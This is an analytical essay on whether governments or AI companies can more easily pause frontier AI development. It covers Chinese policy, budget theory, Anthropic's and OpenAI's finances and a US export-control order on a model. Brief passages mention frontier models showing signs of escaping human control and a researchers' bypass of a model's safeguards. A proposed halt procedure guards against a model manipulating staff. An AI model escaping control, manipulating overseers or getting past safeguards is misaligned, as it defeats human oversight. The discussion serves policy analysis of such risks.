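On November 16, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much starker warning. 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

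Two months earlier, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had described Chinese policymakers as already preparing for some of these dangers. 青原 proposed monitoring, emergency plans, international rules and firm safety limits, along with room for industry to experiment, but did not ask anyone to slow down. jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

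| Date | What officials wrote or said about restraint | What they planned or forecast | What they funded, built or launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2025 | Provinces should not all build the same AI projects | AI device and agent use above 70% by 2027 | Vouchers for companies' computing costs |
| July 2026 | No rush into computing projects; a faster AI law | 4 trillion yuan of computing investment by 2030 | AI computing capacity 2.8 times the year before |
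| November 2026 | A faster AI law; life-cycle safety standards; the Qiushi warning | Emerging industries' output doubled by 2030 | 136 projects to apply new technologies |

Everything in the last column expands China's AI capacity or its use. The government does set some binding limits, and since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. But those rules exempt research and development of AI that the public cannot use, and an intelligence explosion would most likely begin there. The promised law could close that gap, and whether it does will be better evidence of the leadership's intentions than another warning.

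### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In October 2023 Britain's Conservative government chose the University of Edinburgh to host an exascale supercomputer, one able to do a billion billion calculations a second. It was to be 50 times faster than any machine then in the country, according to Scottish Financial Review's *Edinburgh University supercomputer to get £750m* (2025). Scientists in many fields, not only AI researchers, would use it.

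Labour won the general election in July 2024 and by early August had shelved the £800 million supercomputer and a related £500 million fund for AI computing. The government said it had to make savings, after Chancellor Rachel Reeves claimed that the Conservatives had left a £22 billion hole in the public finances, Times Higher Education reported. The science department also said that the Conservatives had promised the money without including it in the department's budget. Conservatives have repeatedly disputed this, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with 750m funding pledge* (2025).

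If the department was right, the project was more an announcement than a program when Labour cancelled it, so there was little to undo, although the university had already spent about £31 million on a building for the machine. Ministers could cancel the project without a new law or a vote on it. The timing also fits Lewis's finding that American agencies are most at risk when one party takes full control from another.

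Ten months later, on June 11, 2025, the same chancellor reversed the decision. Reeves committed up to £750 million to the Edinburgh supercomputer in a spending review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, according to Times Higher Education's *Chancellor restores £750 million fund for Edinburgh supercomputer* (2025). Prime Minister Keir Starmer had just promised another £1 billion to increase Britain's AI computing power twentyfold, according to the UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. The two pledges total about a third more than the £1.3 billion that Labour had shelved, though they may cover different periods.

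The university had the most to lose, and its principal, Peter Mathieson, reportedly lobbied ministers directly. Other researchers wanted the machine too. The James Hutton Institute's *Why a £750 million supercomputer at Edinburgh University will enhance our science* welcomed the reversal and explained how the institute's research would benefit. This support does not show that lobbying caused the reversal, and little of what the university told ministers is public.

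Other explanations for restoring the money are at least as plausible. In October 2024 Reeves changed the government's borrowing rules to allow more investment, which weakened the original reason for the cut. In January 2025 the government adopted an AI plan that included far more public computing power. Labour also faced a Scottish Parliament election in May 2026, and its Scottish secretary, Ian Murray, represented an Edinburgh constituency. This doesn't prove an electoral motive, but Reeves drew attention to the project. She toured the site a month after restoring the money, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Rachel Reeves visits supercomputer to mark UK tech investment*.

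The election made the project easy to stop, but the government could restart it without another election. The university still had its building and its specialists, and Labour had argued only that the country could not afford the computer, not that it was dangerous or useless. Once ministers decided that the country could afford it, they had no reason to keep the project on hold. A halt on safety grounds would not lose its justification when budgets grew. But if ministers imposed it through the same kind of spending decision, they or their successors could also end it without a vote in Parliament.

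## Government budgets and company fundraising compared

A government can keep paying for a failing project out of taxes, while a company has to persuade investors to fund it. Economists have used this difference to explain why governments continue bad projects for longer than companies do. Their theory works well for projects that lose money, but an AI project can be both dangerous and profitable, and investors have little reason to stop a project like that.

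### Why a single funder keeps paying

Around 1980 the Hungarian economist János Kornai described how socialist governments used subsidies, tax relief or easy credit to rescue state firms that lost money. Managers came to expect the rescue, so they worried less about losses. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint.

Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) that rescuing a disappointing project can make sense even for a funder that cares only about money. Suppose a project has already cost 10 and will return 12 only if someone spends another 10. A single funder, such as a government, will spend the second 10 because it gets 12 back. It loses 8 overall, but it would have lost 10 by stopping.

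Suppose instead that the original backer is a small bank with nothing left to lend, so the project needs an outside lender for the second 10. The bank knows the project best, but it has less reason to supervise it closely when much of the benefit would go to the outside lender. With weaker supervision, the outside lender would recover only 8, so it refuses to lend and the project stops.

Most of the benefit comes earlier, when managers decide what to propose. A manager has little reason to start a weak project if nobody will fund the second stage. But the same arrangement discourages good projects that take a long time to earn a return, because they also need a second lender.

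Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu applied the idea to research in *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (1998). A funder that knows it will struggle to stop bad projects tries to screen them out at the start. Its committees turn down some promising ideas and delay others, and these mistakes do the most harm in fields where nobody can predict what will work. Investors with hard budgets can start many projects and drop the failures. On this theory, a government would be slower than a company to start an AI project and to abandon one that fails.

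### When the dangerous project pays

The theory is about projects that turn out to be bad investments. To see what happens with a dangerous project that pays well, suppose the second 10 in the example would now bring in 30 but carry a one-in-ten chance of an accident that costs the public 300. The expected harm is 30, so going ahead would leave society worse off by 10 on average, while an investor who bears none of the harm would gain 20. Even an outside lender who recovers only two-thirds of the return, as before, would get back 20 on a loan of 10.

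A government that counted the public harm in full would stop the project, so in this case a single public funder is more cautious than private investors. The opposite happens with a disappointing project. Real governments count only part of the harm, since a president who cares about votes has little reason to worry about a disaster after the next election. But investors have even less reason to count it, unless they expect to pay for the accident through lawsuits or lost customers.

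Investors could still end much AI development if they lost faith in the profits. This halt would be accidental and might come when the technology posed little danger. The systems most likely to set off an intelligence explosion could also save a company the most money on research, so investors would probably be keenest to fund them.

Private companies can also have soft budgets if a funder has other reasons to keep them going. In 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a large user of its chips. In the original example, an outside lender refused to lend 10 because it would recover only 8. A chipmaker that also made a profit of 3 by selling chips to the project would get 11, so it would lend.

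### What a pause would cost Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The November filing that reported these figures also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

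The ratio makes Anthropic look more fragile than it is. Its revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that only $70 billion of the commitments falls due within 12 months, about a year's revenue if the company stopped growing. The operating loss also included about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, without which Anthropic would have made a profit of roughly $1.4 billion.

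Anthropic could afford to pause training more powerful models for six months, and it could keep selling the ones it has. As a rough upper limit, it would need about $70 billion if it sold nothing for six months, kept spending at its third-quarter rate and also paid half of the $70 billion. That estimate counts some computing costs twice. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and its share offering in November raised over $100 billion more.

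Anthropic's shareholders might object if it paused AI development. The company sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, or 22 to 29 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and investors pay that much only if they expect years of fast growth. Shao (2026) reports in *Anthropic's third quarter results* that even at a lower price, a lot would have to go right for investors to beat the market. According to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, analysts might decide that Anthropic was too slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first. The founders' special share protects them from being outvoted, but it doesn't keep the share price up. A lower price would make it more expensive to raise money later and harder to keep employees who are paid partly in shares.

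OpenAI has much less room to absorb a pause. If a pause held its revenue at the 2026 level of $35 billion a year instead of letting it triple as forecast, the shortfall would be $70 billion a year, or about $35 billion over six months. Lower training costs would offset some of that. But OpenAI already expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, and it would be awkward to announce a pause while asking investors for money on the promise of tripling sales.

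The cost of stopping is also likely to rise. Anthropic told investors that it pays significantly more for computing power on short contracts than under multi-year deals, and it plans to replace the short contracts as its own dedicated data centers open. A company that wants to pause can let a short contract run out, but a long one commits it to paying for years.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

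In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that sorted AI models into capability levels and set out the protections each level needed. The company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped that commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) cites a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt.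 Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. Tests of dangerous capabilities were ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests on biological weapons, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. That made it hard to persuade others to act. The federal government had meanwhile moved toward promoting AI and had little interest in safety rules. Some of the protections needed at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that nobody could currently secure a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

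Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) had already pointed out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

Anthropic still has some commitments to delay development, which apply to models that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level is being careful, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. The July 2026 version still has an appendix of competitor commitments. But neither promise to delay covers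 the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless.

Anthropic did not mention investors in its stated reasons. According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that it made no sense to commit to pausing alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". That could be a polite reference to money, because a company that falls behind its competitors will struggle to raise funds. The documents do not show which concern came first.

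Anthropic raised the subject again in early June 2026, when it had most reason to please investors. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company made a conditional call for a slowdown soon after raising $65 billion and filing confidentially to go public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Needing investors at least did not stop Anthropic from talking about a slowdown, though talking about one is far easier than carrying it out.

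### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A week later the US government showed how much faster it can act when it compels a company. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to take its new model Fable 5 off the market voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, and Fable 5 returned to general use 19 days later, on July 1.

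Very few people had to agree to the export controls on Anthropic's latest AI models. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's undersecretary for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the rules did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, Dawn reported. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

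The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models could find the same weaknesses.

It is harder to say why the government gave way, because it has never published the standard that the models had to meet. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, that the administration's framework for frontier models was still not public, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Any explanation therefore relies on statements from the people involved and some informed guesses.

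Officially, Anthropic fixed the problem by training a new filter that, by the company's own count, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. On June 26, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models after what he described as a review with Anthropic to support American leadership in AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

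Anthropic also promised the government early access to powerful new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Bove points out that the company relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would have been difficult while the government could switch off its products at any time. The administration had its own reasons to settle. On the day it lifted the controls, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American models could hand a victory to Chinese competitors.

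A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were never seriously afraid of the model and were punishing a company that had refused the Pentagon's terms. Part of Anthropic's account fits that suspicion. Anthropic says government testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the new filter that ended this drastic order was only a small improvement. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, and a government worried about hackers might still want a known gap closed.

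Whichever motive mattered most, the order was easy to resolve because officials had a specific complaint that engineers could address in two weeks. If the government halted a model because nobody knew how to control it, Anthropic could not fix the problem with a filter, and the pressure to lift the order would grow every week. The June order is good evidence that a government can stop the use of a model quickly, but it is weak evidence that one could maintain a halt for a year. Chatham House called the administration's approach volatile.

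The order against Anthropic did change another company's behavior. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The government approved a broad release in early July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center treats the order as an implicit threat to every other developer. No company could have got a competitor to cooperate in this way by pausing its own work.

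### Five differences between the two

The table compares a program that the US government pays for with the work of a private AI company.

| | US government program | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it | An agency head or the president, in most cases; Congress, through a law | Executives and the board; the government, if it has the legal power |
| When the money runs out | On a date set by Congress, or never for money with no deadline | When cash is gone and investors refuse more |
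| Cost of a six-month pause | Almost nothing if the money does not expire; otherwise whatever is uncommitted on September 30 | For Anthropic, at most about $70 billion; for OpenAI, perhaps $35 billion of forecast revenue |
| Whether work can resume | Yes, if the staff are still there and Congress still pays | Models can return within a day; customers and researchers may not |
| Power over competitors | Can compel American companies, but not foreign governments | None |

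Governments have the advantage on most of these points. They can afford a pause more easily, and they can prevent domestic competitors from gaining from it. Companies can decide to pause more simply, but they can reverse that decision just as fast, so a voluntary pause lasts only as long as a few executives want it to.

### Three views of the greater obstacle

People who think government projects are harder to stop can point out that nothing forces a government to decide whether to continue one. A company that runs out of cash has to cut something, but a government agency gets new money in most years, often through a stopgap law written without its program in mind. If the work is secret, outsiders may not know that it has gone wrong. An AI project run entirely by the government would have one funder, so no outside lender could refuse it more money.

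Government programs end fairly often, which weakens this view. About one in 26 of the federal agencies Lewis studied closed each year, and Congress has so far refused to give the Genesis Mission the office its sponsors wanted. The view fits an established program with loyal users, such as Maven, much better than a new one.

The opposite view is that governments can stop more easily, because they can survive the lost income and compel everyone else to stop too. The federal government collected more than $5 trillion in 2025, so the $293 million of the main Genesis call would make no difference to its finances. Nixon gave up biological weapons without going through Congress. Within the United States, a law could also solve the problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its pledge, since a rule that bound every American developer would leave the careful ones no further behind. Hastings-Woodhouse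 similarly argues that a single government project could set one standard for pausing without the risk that a less careful company would overtake it.

This view is right about what governments can do but less convincing about whether they will do it. The Trump administration used its power on two finished models but did not interfere with the training of new ones. Stopping that training would cost the government little directly, but it could hurt the stock market and economic growth.

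Others argue that fear of a rival outweighs both budgets and fundraising. The best evidence is that people with very different finances give the same reason for continuing. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. In the spring of 2026 President Trump delayed an order on reporting new AI models, saying he did not want to threaten the lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which made about $100 billion in profit in 2024 and does not need to raise money from investors. If fundraising were the main obstacle, Google should be much readier to pause than OpenAI, but there is little sign of that.

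Google worries mostly about other companies, several of them in California, which an American law could bind. Such a law could not bind China, the rival that worries the White House. Even so, governments have stopped programs while foreign rivals continued, as with the supersonic airliner and nuclear tests, though they had less to lose than they might with AI.

Fear of a rival can also be a reason to stop something. Lutnick withdrew Fable 5 worldwide because he feared Chinese and Russian spies would use it. The same fear can lead a government both to restrict who uses a model and to push companies to build the next one faster. Doing both would not help prevent an intelligence explosion inside a company.

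### How to tell domestic pressure from fear of China

Politicians' statements are poor evidence of their motives. A member of Congress who wants to protect a local contract will talk about China instead, because that sounds better. Stronger evidence would come from cases where either the pressure to protect local contracts or the pressure to compete with China changes while the other stays the same.

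An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training, with each able to check the other's compliance, would test why American politicians had supported racing ahead. Support should fall quickly if they had mainly feared China, but they would find new reasons to keep the programs going if they had mainly wanted jobs and contracts. The closest historical case is the end of the German bomb threat in 1944, but by then American officials were also thinking about Japan and the Soviet Union.

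The threat from China is also the same for every member of Congress at any given moment, whereas AI money is spread unevenly. Researchers could compare how members of the same party vote on the same program, some with a laboratory or drone factory in their state or district and some without. They could also compare programs. An AI system that sorts claims for disability benefits has nothing to do with China, so if agencies defended it as stubbornly as the Pentagon defends Maven, ordinary program momentum would explain more than fear of China does.

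Companies can also be compared with one another, because they face the same competitors with very different amounts of cash. For the richer ones, the evidence so far suggests that competition is a larger obstacle to pausing than the need for money. Anthropic could now afford a six-month pause but has not offered to take one alone. For OpenAI, competition and fundraising are almost impossible to separate, because its ability to raise money depends on staying ahead, which itself requires money.

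Private records would help most. Historians know that officials on the Manhattan Project worried about a congressional investigation because they said so to each other at the time. Comparable memos about AI may not become public for decades.

### Rules for pausing a government project

If the government took over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking, American companies would no longer compete to build it. But the fear of China would remain, and the project would also face the pressures of a government program. Hastings-Woodhouse does not recommend a takeover but has proposed rules to make a government AGI program easier to stop.

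Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and immediate danger. They would ask a designated colleague to carry out the halt. This colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and a board of technical experts would have the final say on whether to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt. The procedure is based on Toyota's production line, which any worker on the line can stop by pulling a cord.

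The project would also have to stop by default at certain points, including before training, before using a finished model for its own research, and before giving the model access to new systems. It could continue only if the technical teams made a documented argument that doing so was safe and the board approved by more than a simple majority. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to make that argument for very advanced models by the time the models are ready to be trained, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

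Such rules deal well with some of the reasons people keep projects going. They would make somebody other than the model's builders take responsibility for continuing, whereas in a normal program somebody has to take the blame for stopping. They would also spare a junior engineer from having to argue with a general. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that staff could misuse the power to sabotage a project, and suggests limiting that risk by requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour.

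They do less to counter pressure from above. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that the project might accept some risk of catastrophe when test results were unclear, for fear of being overtaken by an adversary. A board that Congress set up by law could resist that pressure for a time, but a determined president could replace its members unless the law prevented it, and Congress could change the law. This is partly why the proposal includes work on ways to verify an international agreement. The board would also have less reason to hurry a restart if Congress gave the project funds without a deadline.

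### When the government depends on the companies

For now the US government mostly buys AI from companies, so the pressure on those companies to keep growing for their investors also affects politicians. Data center builders, chipmakers and power companies expect to receive the $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend. If the government halted the development of more powerful models, some of those orders and construction jobs might disappear, and people's retirement savings might lose some of their value. Estimates of how much AI adds to economic growth vary widely, but a president facing an election may not want to risk a recession.

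Government support can also make investors bolder. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance AI infrastructure. She soon said the company was not seeking one, and the White House adviser David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI. But lenders may still expect help if the companies become important enough to the economy or the military. In the earlier example, a lender who would recover only 8 refused to lend 10. If it expected to receive just over 2 more from the government, it would lend. The market, which had been able to stop a disappointing project, would then behave like the single funder, and the companies would sign larger contracts, making a later halt more expensive.

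Companies can also depend on the government. Anthropic made its concessions in June partly because it needed the government's goodwill, and a company with no federal contracts and no plans to sell shares might have gone to court instead. The government also has only a few companies to persuade when it relies on a few large ones.

The US government could try to pay AI companies to stop, as it paid the nuclear weapons laboratories when it gave up testing, but the bill would be much larger. Covering half of what Anthropic owes over the next 12 months, to stop that one company for six months, would cost about $35 billion. That is nearly eight times the $4.5 billion a year that the laboratories' research program eventually cost, without adjusting for inflation.
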